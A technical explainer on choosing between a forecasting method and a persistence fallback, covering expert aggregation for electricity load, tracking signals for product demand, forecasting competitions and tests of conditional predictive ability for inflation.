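$$w_P = \frac{e^{-\eta L_P}}{e^{-\eta L_M} + e^{-\eta L_P}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta (L_M - L_P)}}$$

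and the model gets the rest. The difference $L_M - L_P$ is the sum of all loss differentials so far. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how strongly the weights respond to it. As *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part i* (2025) explains, a very large $\eta$ puts all the weight on the forecaster with the best record so far, while an $\eta$ near zero gives a plain average.

In the invented example below, load is 50 gigawatts before period 1. The loss is the absolute error divided by 10, assuming no error exceeds 10 gigawatts, and $\eta$ is 1.

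| Period | Load | Model | Persistence | Weight on persistence | Weighted forecast | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 53 | 50 | 0.500 | 51.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 55 | 50 | 54 | 0.426 | 51.7 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 53 | 47 | 55 | 0.525 | 51.2 | 1.8 |

The weights start equal. In period 1 the model's loss is 0.1 and persistence's is 0.4, so the rule multiplies the weights by $e^{-0.1} = 0.905$ and $e^{-0.4} = 0.670$. Dividing by their sum gives persistence a weight of 0.670/1.575 = 0.426. In period 2 the losses are 0.5 and 0.1, which bring the total losses to 0.6 and 0.5, and the weight on persistence rises to 0.525. After period 3 the totals are 1.2 and 0.7, and the weight on persistence is 0.622.

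Over the three periods, the absolute errors add up to 12 for the model, 7 for persistence and 7.6 for the weighted forecast. In period 3 the weighted forecast has a smaller error than either of the others, because the model and persistence forecasts lie on opposite sides of the actual load.

### The guarantee

The rule's guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, provided the losses are convex and lie between 0 and 1. Convex means that the loss of an average of forecasts is never larger than the average of their losses. Absolute and squared errors both meet these conditions once the forecaster divides them by their largest possible value.

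Let each weight start at 1, before any rescaling, and let $W$ be their sum. $W$ starts at 2 and ends no lower than $e^{-\eta L^*}$, where $L^*$ is the accumulated loss of the better forecaster. In each period $W$ shrinks by a factor equal to the weighted average of $e^{-\eta \ell}$ over the two losses $\ell$. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, limits that factor to at most $e^{-\eta \bar{\ell} + \eta^2/8}$, where $\bar{\ell}$ is the weighted average loss. By convexity, the weighted forecast's own loss is no larger than $\bar{\ell}$. Multiplying the factors over $T$ periods and taking logarithms gives

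$$L_{\text{weighted}} - L^* \le \frac{\ln 2}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}$$

The first term comes from starting without knowing which forecaster is better, and the second comes from reacting to each period's losses. The two are equal when $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln 2 / T}$, and the limit is then $\sqrt{T \ln 2 / 2}$. Over 1,000 periods that is about 19, or 0.019 per period. *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues, 2012) proves a version for $N$ forecasters, with $\ln N$ in place of $\ln 2$, that also covers forecasters that are sometimes inactive.

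The guarantee compares the weighted forecast with whichever single forecaster was better over the whole record. If the model is much better in the first half and persistence is much better in the second, both have mediocre totals, and the weighted forecast may be mediocre too. The guarantee also does not imply any gain over a plain average.

The 0.019 is also a share of the largest possible loss, which can be far above a typical one. If the largest possible error is ten times the typical error, a typical squared loss is 0.01 of the largest, and the guarantee allows the weighted forecast to have nearly three times the better forecaster's squared error. The guarantee also requires a known limit on losses, which many applications lack. *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (2026) tests running weights on French daily load from 2019 to January 2021. According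 to the paper, its guarantee applies to a version that clips each forecast to a fixed range, but its experiments use unclipped forecasts.

### Letting weights recover

If the model beats persistence for a long time, the weight on persistence can become too small to recover in time when the model gets worse. Suppose the model's loss is smaller than that of persistence by 0.1 per period for 200 periods and then larger by 0.3 per period for 40 periods, with $\eta = 0.5$. After the first 200 periods, the weight on persistence is about 0.00005. The weight would take 67 periods of the larger loss to reach one half, and after 40 it is still below 2%.

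The fixed-share rule, which Herbster and Warmuth introduced in 1998, corrects this by redistributing a small fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight equally after each update. With two forecasters,

$$w_P \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,w_P + \frac{\alpha}{2}$$

so no weight can fall below $\alpha/2$. With $\alpha = 0.01$ in the same example, persistence still has about 9% of the weight at the end of the good spell and passes one half after 14 bad periods. A larger $\alpha$ shortens the delay but leaves more weight on the worse forecaster while the model is doing well, much like the trade-off between false switches and delay for a trailing window.

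Devaine and colleagues extend the guarantee to this rule. It now limits the excess over the best sequence of forecasters that changes at most $m$ times:

$$\sqrt{\frac{T}{2}\Big((m+1)\ln N + (T-1)\,H\big(\tfrac{m}{T-1}\big)\Big)}, \qquad H(x) = -x\ln x - (1-x)\ln(1-x)$$

For two forecasters, 1,000 periods and 10 changes, the limit is about 178, or 0.18 per period. That is more than nine times the earlier limit, but the comparison is much harder because the sequence of forecasters is chosen with advance knowledge of when to switch.

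### Results on Slovakian and French load

Devaine and colleagues tested these rules on two sets of day-ahead forecasts. The Slovakian set has 35 forecasters and covers the hour from 11:00 to noon every day from 2005 to 2007. The French set has 24 forecasters and covers every half-hour on 320 days from September 2007 to August 2008, leaving out public holidays, the winter break and some other unusual days. On the French set, the rules had to set the weights at noon and keep them for 24 hours.

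They also tried a version of each rule that updates the weights with the gradient of the loss. For example, if the weighted forecast was too high, this version raises the weights of forecasters who gave lower values, even if they were less accurate on their own. Its guarantee is relative to the best fixed blend of forecasters instead of the best single forecaster.

The table gives root mean squared errors. As they ran, the rules used the learning rates and $\alpha$ that had worked best up to that point.

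| Forecast | Slovakia (megawatts) | France (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single forecaster | 30.4 | 0.782 |
| Plain average | 31.1 | 0.724 |
| Exponential weights | 30.7 | 0.724 |
| Exponential weights, gradient version | 28.4 | 0.640 |
| Fixed share | 27.8 | 0.658 |
| Fixed share, gradient version | 28.5 | 0.623 |

Ordinary exponential weights gained almost nothing over a plain average, while fixed share and the gradient versions gained more. In Slovakia, fixed share had 9% less error than the best single forecaster and 11% less than the plain average. In France, the gradient version of fixed share had 20% less error than the best single forecaster and 14% less than the average. The comparison with single forecasters is imperfect because some of them forecast only on certain days, and their errors cover only those days.

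Devaine and colleagues found that the learning rates recommended by theory performed poorly. In France, the rates were so small that the rules nearly reproduced the plain average. The theory has to allow for the worst possible losses, and the Slovakian load could reach 1,020 megawatts. With 35 forecasters available every day for 1,095 days, the guarantee for exponential weights would allow a root mean squared error of about 207 megawatts, almost seven times the actual error. The good results therefore come much more from the data and the tuning than from the guarantee.

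In France, fixed share clearly beat the best fixed blend between noon and 21:00 but was slightly worse between 6:00 and noon the next day. This suggests the latest errors are most useful for the first few hours after an update. The weighted forecasts also had fewer large errors than the best single forecaster.

Persistence was not among the French forecasters. Fifteen were variants of one regression model, eight were variants of another, and the last searched for past days with a similar load curve, which makes it the most similar to seasonal persistence. Devaine and colleagues had no information on how the Slovakian forecasters worked. The results therefore show the value of weighting several capable models but give no direct evidence on persistence as a fallback.

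### Newer tests

When the forecasters are similar in accuracy, a plain average is hard to beat. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (2026) produces a separate load forecast from each of several weather services and combines them. At a 24-hour horizon, several weighting methods gave very similar results, and a plain average achieved most of the gain. At short horizons, forecasts based on the French weather service's data were much more accurate than the others, so they received more weight.

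Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, studied forecasters of very unequal quality. They used the day-ahead load forecasts that grid operators publish for seven European zones, in data ending in January 2019. The default was the operator's own forecast, and persistence was not in the pool. They added two correctors that learn to adjust the operator's forecast, one fixed after training and one that kept learning from new errors, and combined all three forecasts with exponential weights. The table shows the percentage change in mean squared error relative to the operator's forecast.

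| Zone | Fixed corrector | Updating corrector | Weighted combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | −41.1 | −57.5 | −57.3 |
| Germany | −25.1 | −20.5 | −25.0 |
| Italy | −9.8 | +48.2 | −10.1 |
| Portugal | −2.8 | +1.1 | −2.4 |
| Denmark | +1.0 | +84.9 | −0.5 |
| Croatia | +0.1 | +35.2 | −0.3 |
| Belgium | +0.5 | +20.6 | −0.1 |

In every zone the combination either beat the best single forecaster by a small margin or came within half a percentage point of it. It helped mostly by avoiding the harmful corrector. A plain average of the three reduced the error in only four zones and raised it by several percent in Denmark and Croatia, because it always gave the harmful corrector a third of the weight.

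A simpler correction, adding the mean of the operator's recent errors to its forecast, cut the squared error by an average of 18% across the zones, against 14% for the combination. But it raised the error by 23% in Denmark, where the operator was already accurate. When Kim and colleagues added this correction to the pool, the combination's average gain grew to 21%, but it became 5% worse than the operator's forecast in Denmark. They explain that weights can mislead when a forecaster changes quickly, because the latest known errors come from an older version of it.

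The starting weights also matter, especially on a short record. In a test on exchange rates, one corrector alone raised the squared error by 65%. When that corrector was combined with the original model at equal starting weights, the combination ended 5.8% worse than the model alone. When Kim and colleagues set the starting weights by running the weighting rule on earlier data, the combination matched the model from the first forecast onward. A forecaster adding persistence to a pool could set the starting weights the same way.

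Operators publish a first load figure within an hour and a settled one up to three months later, and the two differ by an average of 0.6% in Hungary and 9.4% in Italy. When Kim and colleagues had the rule learn from the first figures and judged it on the settled ones, it improved forecasts in only four of the seven zones. Learning from the settled figures restored the gain in all seven, even with an extra 30-day delay. A bias in the first figures affects every forecaster that learns from them, so shifting weight among those forecasters cannot remove it.

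Kim and colleagues also describe a 2025 study that comes closer to pairing a model with persistence. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo combined the Italian operator's regional load forecasts with daily seasonal persistence, using weights from a regression rather than exponential weights, and improved on the operator's forecasts. The result suggests that the previous day's load can help even when the main forecast is professional.

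Deng and Wang (2026) use a different kind of fallback in *Fusion Gains Depend on the Implementation and the Calibration Target*. Their default is a trained model that uses one source of data, and the alternative is a model that uses two. They choose between them once, on held-out data. They test prediction intervals (ranges meant to contain the outcome) on 18 tasks, several of them about power use. On one household's power consumption, all four ways of combining the two sources did clearly worse than using one source.

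Across repeated training runs, choosing on held-out data improved the average score by 2.2 to 6.3% over the single-source default. Under one method of setting interval widths, it did worse than the default in 4 to 6% of runs. Under another, it did worse in 19 to 23% of runs for three of the four combining methods. In a final test on eight tasks that Deng and Wang had set aside, the choice was right in all 32 cases. The relative accuracy of the two models on the held-out data closely matched that on the test data, with a rank correlation of 0.95. A one-time choice works well when relative accuracy carries over in this way, and running weights are most useful when it does not.

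## Product demand and other business series

A company with thousands of products needs a new forecast for each one every week or month. Planners have time to review only a few of them, so software has to check recent errors automatically. The usual check is the tracking signal, which divides a method's accumulated error by its average absolute error. R. G. Brown proposed it, and D. W. Trigg published a modified version in 1964. SAP's *Monitoring the Selected Forecast Model* describes business software that calculates a tracking signal with every forecast.

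### The tracking signal

If a method misses too high as often as too low, the total of its errors stays near zero, but if it is biased, meaning that it misses in one direction on average, the total keeps growing. Dividing this total by the average absolute error makes it comparable between products that sell in tens and products that sell in thousands.

Gardner (1985), in *CUSUM vs Smoothed-Error Forecast Monitoring Schemes*, tested tracking signals on exponential smoothing, a method that moves each forecast a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the latest observation. With $e_t$ for the error in period $t$, the signal $C_t$ is

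$$S_t = S_{t-1} + e_t, \qquad A_t = \alpha|e_t| + (1-\alpha)A_{t-1}, \qquad C_t = \left|\frac{S_t}{A_t}\right|$$

Here $S_t$ is the accumulated error and $A_t$ is an average absolute error that gives recent periods more weight. The software raises an alarm when $C_t$ passes a limit. For $\alpha = 0.1$, Gardner set the limit at 6.325, which gives one false alarm per 100 periods on average.

In the invented example below, a product sells about 100 units a week, and its forecasts have an average absolute error of 10 units. Demand then rises to about 120 units a week.

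| Week | Sales | Forecast | Error | Accumulated error | Average absolute error | Signal | Persistence error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 100 | 30 | 30 | 12.0 | 2.5 | 30 |
| 2 | 103 | 103 | 0 | 30 | 10.8 | 2.8 | −27 |
| 3 | 123 | 103 | 20 | 50 | 11.7 | 4.3 | 20 |
| 4 | 115 | 105 | 10 | 60 | 11.5 | 5.2 | −8 |
| 5 | 136 | 106 | 30 | 90 | 13.4 | 6.7 | 21 |

The signal passes 6.325 in week 5, when the forecast has covered only about a third of the rise. Trigg's version replaces the accumulated error with a smoothed error, so older errors count less in the numerator. It reaches 0.56 in week 5, above Gardner's limit of 0.466, so it also gives an alarm.

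Gardner compared the two versions on 1,000 simulated series for each combination of settings. With both smoothing fractions at 0.1, the accumulated-error version took an average of 18 periods to detect a jump of half a standard deviation, compared with 57 for Trigg's version. For jumps of 1.5 standard deviations or more, Trigg's version was about one period faster. Gardner recommended the accumulated error for expensive or fast-selling products, where small changes matter, and Trigg's version for the rest. *Dominant tracking signals* (1988) reached the opposite conclusion using different measures of performance. It also found that published alarm limits can give false-alarm rates far from the stated ones. Even at a stated rate of 1%, a company with 10,000 products would get about 100 false alarms every period.

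Large errors that cancel out do not raise an alarm. Suppose a product sells 100 units every week, so a persistence forecast has no error, while a planner's forecasts alternate between 60 and 140. The planner's accumulated error alternates between 40 and 0, and with the starting values used above the signal never exceeds 3.1.

### Why an alarm does not justify persistence

In the example, the method's mean absolute error over the five weeks is 18.0, compared with 21.2 for persistence. The alarm is correct because the forecasts are too low, but falling back to persistence would have increased the error. The tracking signal compares a method's errors with zero, while a fallback decision depends on the loss differential between the method and persistence.

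The two questions differ most on noisy series. If sales vary around a steady level with standard deviation $\sigma$, persistence has an expected squared error of $2\sigma^2$. Exponential smoothing with $\alpha = 0.1$ has an expected squared error of $1.05\sigma^2$ plus the square of any remaining bias. After a jump in the level, the bias shrinks by a tenth each period, so it is already smaller when the alarm sounds. The table combines these formulas with Gardner's average detection times for the accumulated error.

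| Size of jump | Periods until alarm | Bias left in the next forecast | Squared error of smoothing | Squared error of persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 18.1 | 0.07σ | 1.06σ² | 2σ² |
| 1.0σ | 8.4 | 0.41σ | 1.22σ² | 2σ² |
| 1.5σ | 5.9 | 0.81σ | 1.70σ² | 2σ² |
| 2.0σ | 4.7 | 1.22σ | 2.54σ² | 2σ² |
| 3.0σ | 3.6 | 2.05σ | 5.27σ² | 2σ² |

After the alarm, persistence is more accurate than the existing method only if the jump was about two standard deviations or more, because smaller jumps leave too little bias. Its advantage lasts about two periods after a jump of 2σ and about seven after a jump of 3σ. For smaller jumps, the forecaster should keep the method and correct the bias, for instance by restarting the smoothing from the average of the latest few observations.

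### Morlidge's supply-chain sample

Companies often forecast less accurately than persistence without noticing. For *How Good Is a "Good" Forecast?*, Steve Morlidge collected forecasts and sales from eight businesses that sold to consumers or to other companies. All eight used statistical forecasting software. The nine samples covered about 17,500 products over an average of 29 periods, mostly months, and all but one contained forecasts for one period ahead. For each product, he divided the mean absolute error of the company's forecasts by that of persistence over the same periods.

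The ratio of the companies' forecast error to persistence error was above 1 for 52% of the products, so persistence would have been more accurate for them. This share ranged from 42% in the best company to 62% in the worst. Each company's median ratio was between 0.94 and 1.06. After Morlidge excluded two outlying companies, the average ratio weighted by sales volume was 0.96, so the companies did slightly better on high-volume products.

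A ratio slightly below 1 is less of a failure than it may seem. When sales vary randomly around a constant level, persistence has twice the squared error of the best possible forecast, so even the best forecast has a ratio of about 0.7. Trends and seasonal patterns make lower ratios possible, but only 5% of the products had a ratio below 0.5.

The ratio matters to a warehouse because a company that holds a fixed stock and each period reorders exactly what it sold is using persistence, with last period's sales as its forecast. Morlidge argues that forecasting is worthwhile only if it allows the company to hold less safety stock than this policy requires. A ratio above 1 means that the company needs more safety stock than it would under the policy.

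Part of the 52% may come from the error measure. At least a third of the sales figures in the sample were zero, and very low forecasts tend to have the lowest absolute error for products that rarely sell. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, simulated products that sell in about three periods out of ten. Forecasting average sales gave a scaled error of 0.92 to 0.98, where 1 is the one-step error of persistence on the earlier data. Forecasting zero every time gave 0.67 to 0.72, although a company that stocked by that forecast would have nothing to sell. On such a product, a forecast a third above average sales would score about 1.0, roughly level with persistence.

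### Why the 52% does not identify the products to switch

Morlidge calculated each ratio after the sales were known. Switching every product with a ratio above 1 to persistence would by definition have improved those past forecasts, but a company has to choose its method before the next period. Mike Gilliland makes this point in *A naive forecast is not necessarily bad*, written for the software company SAS. Morlidge says forecasters cannot yet identify poor forecasts beforehand, and he treats persistence as a last resort.

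As in the simulated series, a short record can cause false switches, even when the method is ideal. Take products whose sales are random noise around a constant level, and a method that always forecasts the level. In any one period, persistence has the smaller error with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arctan(1/2)}{\pi} \approx 0.35$$

when the noise is normally distributed. A company that switched products on the latest month's result would move about 3,500 of 10,000 such products to persistence and raise their typical error by 41%. Longer records reduce the mistakes, but with 29 periods and many ratios close to 1, luck still decides on which side of 1 many products fall.

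Even the best forecasting methods often lose to persistence. Morlidge examined 334 monthly industry series from the M3 competition, which published its results in 2000. Experts in the competition had applied 24 methods to 3,003 series. One month ahead, each method did worse than persistence on more than 30% of the industry series. The failures were scattered across these series, so a group of difficult series doesn't explain them.

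Persistence is hardest to beat for products with stable sales, because last month's sales are already a good forecast. Gilliland quotes Morlidge's observation that a company can have small percentage errors on such products and still do worse than persistence. In a sample of 11,000 items, Morlidge found ratios of forecast error to persistence error well above 1 among those with the steadiest sales, perhaps because of needless manual adjustments. For these items, leaving the statistical forecast unadjusted may help as much as switching to persistence.

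In that sample, Morlidge counted error above half of persistence's as avoidable. Products with both high sales and error ratios above 0.85 made up 6% of the items but 64% of the avoidable error, so the effort should go to them. For products with low sales, he suggests simple smoothing, and persistence only where sales resemble a random walk.

### One method for all or a choice for each item

A company could choose among several methods separately for each item instead of switching to persistence. *Evaluation of Aggregate and Individual Forecast Method Selection Rules* (Fildes, 1989) compared this with using one method for every item, on 263 series from a single organisation. The two approaches were similarly accurate at short horizons, and choosing for each item was more accurate at longer ones. But the choice of a single method was also subject to sampling error when it was based on limited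 data. When Fildes based it on many series and many starting dates, the single method was about as accurate as choosing for each item, and simpler.

Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Simple versus complex selection rules for forecasting many time series*, repeated the comparison with 998 monthly series from M3 and 12 methods, including persistence. They used the first 48 months of each series to fit the methods, the next 42 to compare them and the last 36 as a test, forecasting up to 18 months ahead. They tried four rules for choosing a method:

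- the best fit to the past data
- the smallest past error one month ahead
- the smallest past error at the horizon in question
- the smallest past error averaged over all horizons

Choosing the best method for each series would have cut the median percentage error by 25 to 30% compared with the best single method, but the selection rules achieved only a small part of this gain. Choosing the method that best fit the past data was ineffective. The most effective rule chose the method with the lowest past forecast error, averaged over all horizons. With pools of two to four methods whose errors had low correlation, this rule beat using a single method for all series in 88% of the pools and a plain average of the methods in 90%, though these percentages don't measure the size of the improvement. The best strategy for the whole dataset had a median error only 4.7% below that of a standard smoothing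 method. Fildes and Petropoulos identified this strategy from the test results, so a forecaster choosing in advance would probably gain less.

Choosing a method for each series worked best on seasonal and trending series, where even a short record shows that some methods are unsuited. It also worked better when the methods' ranking was stable over time. On the quarter of series with the most stable ranking, it cut the error by about 1% compared with using a single method throughout and 9% compared with a plain average. On the other series, a plain average was usually safer. Using one method for a whole group of series won 66% of the comparisons when that method was among the best three for the group. When it was not, choosing for each series won 74%.

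Fildes and Petropoulos called a series unpredictable if persistence had beaten the median of the other methods over the 42 comparison months. In the test months, persistence was still among the best methods on these series, as measured by relative absolute error. Past performance against persistence can therefore indicate later performance, at least when the record is long and averages forecasts at 18 horizons from dozens of starting dates. But choosing among many methods for each series did better than using persistence alone. It gave the lowest median error, 11.5% below the typical error from using one method for all series.

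Choosing a forecasting model by the features of a series has brought small gains at most. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether features such as trend or changing seasonality could guide this choice on new datasets. An overall ranking put the best model among its top three in 138 of 211 cases (65.4%), and rankings for the relevant feature did so in 145 (68.7%). Ebrahim and colleagues tried to predict how Google's pretrained model TimesFM-3 would compare with an automatic ARIMA model (a standard statistical method) on 1,000 real series, using its results on the most similar simulated series. Their predictions were no better than a constant guess, with a correlation of 0.06 between predicted and actual results.

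### Persistence against current methods

Competitions on large mixed collections of series show how much accuracy is lost by using persistence instead of a better method. The M4 competition in 2018 used 100,000 series, almost all yearly, quarterly or monthly. It scored entries relative to Naive2, which is persistence applied to seasonally adjusted data, so Naive2 scored 1 and lower was better. Only one of the six entries that relied purely on machine learning beat Naive2. The leading entries, which combined several statistical methods or mixed them with neural networks, clearly beat it.

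Ebrahim and colleagues scored newer models on the official M4 test period for 1,000 monthly series with long histories.

| Forecast | Score relative to Naive2 |
|---|---|
| Best M4 entry on this sample, a weighted combination | 0.831 |
| M4 winner, smoothing with a neural network | 0.848 |
| TiRex, pretrained | 0.855 |
| TimesFM-3, pretrained | 0.862 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.891 |
| Naive2 | 1.000 |
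| Seasonal persistence | 1.161 |

Seasonal persistence does worse than Naive2 because it repeats values up to a year old, so it misses recent growth. The pretrained models came close to the best specialised entries of 2018, though the M4 data are public and some pretrained models may have been trained on them.

To rule that out, Ebrahim and colleagues simulated 7,200 new series from nine processes, with histories of 24 to 200 observations, and forecast 12 steps ahead. Their simple benchmark was persistence for the seven nonseasonal processes and seasonal persistence for the two seasonal ones. For each of the 36 combinations of process and history length, they divided every method's error by the smallest error among the methods.

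| Method | Median ratio to the best | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 |
| Persistence or seasonal persistence | 1.20 | 5.65 |

Persistence had its worst ratio on a series still growing towards a ceiling, where it forecasts no further growth. On these processes, falling back from TimesFM-3 to persistence would usually have raised the error, sometimes several times over. TimesFM-3 is not safer than persistence for every kind of series, however. The same kind of model does worse than persistence on market prices because those series have almost no pattern to learn.

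Zhang and colleagues found a similar ranking on GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark drawn from many fields, and on a second collection. They strengthened eight kinds of pattern in the real data, then compared seven pretrained models with persistence, seasonal persistence and two straight-line forecasts. TimesFM-3 was the most accurate on at least five of the eight patterns in every test set. They also measured how closely each forecast followed the strengthened pattern, on a scale where 0 is a perfect response and 1 means the forecast did not change. Their trend test did not change the last observed value, so a persistence forecast would score exactly 1. A straight-line forecast responded best to the stronger trend, well ahead of the pretrained models, which may tend to pull their forecasts back towards an average.

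### Exceptions

Seasonal persistence tends to beat methods that must estimate the season when the history is very short. On simulated monthly data with only two years of history, an automatic smoothing method had a scaled error of 3.03, even though a smoothing process had generated the series. Seasonal persistence had an error of 1.14 and TimesFM-3 had 1.15. The smoothing method never selected a seasonal form because two cycles were too few to justify one. On a second simulated seasonal process, seasonal persistence beat TimesFM-3 at every history length, and automatic ARIMA beat TimesFM-3 by more than 20% once it had four cycles. Seasonal persistence has this advantage only when the length of the season is known. In a variant where a statistical test had to find the length, the test could not run on two years of data, and the error of seasonal persistence on the second process rose from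 1.09 to 4.26.

This exception is weaker on real data. When Ebrahim and colleagues cut the M4 histories to 24 months, the scaled error was 1.03 for TiRex, 1.18 for automatic ARIMA and 1.31 for seasonal persistence. Year-over-year growth probably explains much of the difference, since seasonal persistence ignores it.

Yearly series are often short as well. *Forecasting Commencing Enrolments Under Data Sparsity* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2026) forecasts new enrolments at one university a year ahead, using 19 yearly figures each for domestic and international students. For domestic students, persistence ranked near the top when the models used only past enrolments, but it dropped when some pretrained models also received an index of the university's operating conditions. For international students, a pretrained model ranked first. With so few forecasts to compare, small differences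 in rank could easily be due to chance.

Persistence also does well on a series that has stopped growing. In a test where Ebrahim and colleagues extended the horizon to 48 steps, one simulated series had already levelled off near 200. TimesFM-3 forecast a fall to 128 by the last step, and its scaled error was 8.37, compared with 2.51 for automatic ARIMA and 1.11 for persistence. The researchers could not establish why the model forecast a decline.

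On 65 to 72% of the simulated series for products that rarely sell, persistence had a slightly smaller absolute error than TimesFM-3, but its average error was larger. About 70% of the observations were zero, so persistence usually forecast zero for all 12 periods and scored well. When the last observation was a sale, it forecast a sale of the same size in every period. A planner who fell back to persistence would order nothing for most of these products and far too much for the others, so the average of past sales is a better fallback.

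## Inflation, output and stock returns in the United States

In *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?* (2001), the economists Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian tested a no-change forecast for American inflation, which assumes that prices will rise as much over the next year as they did over the last one. Over the previous fifteen years, the no-change forecast was at least as accurate as the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts and models based on the Phillips curve, which links inflation to unemployment or other measures of slack in the economy. Those models and the staff forecasts were also no better than a coin flip at predicting whether inflation would rise or fall.

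Atkeson and Ohanian's forecast is persistence applied to annual inflation. In quarterly terms it averages the last four quarters, so it filters out some noise but reacts slowly when the underlying rate moves. Eklund and colleagues' formula for a shifting level plus noise implies that averaging four quarters predicts the next quarter's inflation better than repeating the latest one if the variance of the shifts is less than about 0.86 times the variance of the noise.

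In *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, Stock and Watson (2007) found that the no-change forecast clearly beat standard models a year or more ahead between 1984 and 2004, but not at shorter horizons or from 1970 to 1983. They traced the change to the underlying rate of inflation, which moved a great deal in the 1970s and much less after the mid-1980s. A forecaster who chose the method with the better record up to 1983 and kept it would have used the wrong one for the next twenty years. Switching would have helped if information available at the time could have shown when to switch.

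### Forecasting the loss differential

The simplest fallback rule takes for granted that the latest loss differentials will continue. Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2006, proposed estimating from past data whether they do. The forecaster regresses the loss differential $d$ on something known when the forecast is made, $z_t$:

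$$d_{t+h} = a + b\,z_t + u_{t+h}$$

$z_t$ might be the latest known loss differential or an indicator of recession. The forecaster first tests the hypothesis that nothing known today helps to predict which forecast will be more accurate, which implies that $a$ and $b$ are both zero. If the test rejects that hypothesis, the forecaster uses the fitted regression to predict the next loss differential. The forecaster then chooses persistence if the prediction is above zero and the method otherwise. Giacomini and White also allow a threshold other than zero.

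Suppose that a method's loss differentials against persistence over nine quarters were −1, −3, −3, −2, −2, 1, 2, 0 and 1, and that $z_t$ is the latest of them. The nine values give eight pairs of one quarter and the next. The earlier values in the pairs average −1 and the later ones −0.75. Multiplying each pair's deviations from these averages and adding up gives 16, and the squared deviations of the earlier values add up to 24. The estimates are therefore

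$$b = \frac{16}{24} = 0.67, \qquad a = -0.75 - 0.67 \times (-1) = -0.08$$

and the prediction for the tenth quarter is $-0.08 + 0.67 \times 1 = 0.58$. The rule chooses persistence, although the method had the smaller loss on average over the nine quarters, by 0.78. Had the latest value been −2, the estimates would have been $b = 0.54$ and $a = -0.58$. The prediction would then have been −1.67, and the method would have stayed in use.

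The test is less decisive. For one-period-ahead forecasts, its simplest version multiplies the number of pairs by the share of the sum of squared loss differentials that the regression explains. This gives $8 \times 0.47 = 3.8$, below the 5% critical value of 5.99 for two coefficients. If the loss differential were unpredictable, a value at least this high would occur about 15% of the time, and eight pairs are too few for the test's large-sample theory. A cautious forecaster would therefore keep the method.

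If the forecaster leaves out $z_t$, the estimate of $a$ is the average loss differential, and the procedure becomes the simplest fallback rule with the whole estimation period as its window. Including a recent average as $z_t$ lets the regression estimate how much of that average carries forward. With an unlimited record of the simulated series that has 40 bad periods after every 200 good ones, a regression of the next loss differential on the 10-period window mean has a slope of 0.41 and an intercept of −0.04. The rule then switches to persistence only when the window mean is above about 0.10, and the gain per cycle rises from 9.9 to 12.4. With only 10 bad periods per cycle, the slope is 0.10 and the window mean would have to exceed 1.4. That almost never happens, so the forecaster almost always stays with the method, and the loss of 7.5 per cycle disappears.

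Real records are much shorter. With 100 past periods, the slope of 0.41 would have a standard error of about 0.24, so the estimated threshold could be far from the best one. Even with several hundred monthly observations and a 10% significance level, Giacomini and White's test detected a correlation of 0.15 to 0.2 between successive loss differentials in a little more than half of their simulations.

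The test cannot detect a pattern in relative accuracy if $z_t$ omits the information that predicts it, and including many irrelevant variables dilutes the relevant ones. Giacomini and White recommend using measures of past relative performance and business-cycle indicators.

Giacomini and White (2006) compare forecasting methods rather than models, and a method includes how the forecaster estimates the model and how much data they use. A model that describes the economy well can forecast badly if its coefficients are imprecise. They forecast eight American economic series from 146 candidate predictors. For prices, three leading ways of handling so many predictors did no better than an autoregression. For output and other real variables, shrinking the coefficients towards simple values did best. Selecting predictors step by step was often worse than an autoregression or a random walk.

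### An objection to the test

Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, argue that the hypothesis behind the test is almost never true. Let $f_M$ be the method's forecast, $f_P$ the persistence forecast and $\mu$ the value to expect given everything known today. Under squared error, the expected loss differential is

$$(f_P - f_M)(2\mu - f_M - f_P)$$

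If the two forecasts differ, this is zero only if $\mu$ is exactly halfway between them. If persistence gives 2% inflation and the method gives 3%, expected inflation must be 2.5%. When the forecaster re-estimates the method's coefficients next quarter and they change, expected inflation must move to the new midpoint. Inflation does not depend on a forecaster's estimation errors in this way. Zhu and Timmermann also prove that the hypothesis fails whenever the expected outcome depends on data older than the forecaster's estimation window, as it does in many standard models.

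Giacomini and White knew the midpoint condition and used it to simulate data on which their hypothesis held. The disagreement is about whether any real data resemble these.

The objection has practical consequences for researchers who use the test to check whether two forecasts are equally accurate on average. The simplest version of the test assumes that successive loss differentials are uncorrelated, as they would be under the original hypothesis. When Zhu and Timmermann simulated two equally accurate forecasts of a series with very skewed shocks, this version wrongly rejected equality in 42 to 56% of samples at a nominal level of 5%, even with 20,000 forecasts. The usual correction for correlated loss differentials reduced the rate only to about 23%. Their alternative divides the record into a few blocks and applies an ordinary t-test to the block averages. With two blocks, it wrongly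 rejected equality in 6 to 7% of samples.

The rule for choosing a forecast is still valid despite the objection, because the rule does not require the expected loss differential to be zero. The formula also shows that a useful signal has to indicate whether the outcome is likely to be closer to $f_P$ or to $f_M$. But if the hypothesis is false for nearly every pair of forecasts, rejecting it is weak support for switching, because a long enough record will lead to a rejection even when the predictable part of the loss differential is too small to use. The rule's accuracy on data that the forecaster did not use to estimate it is better evidence.

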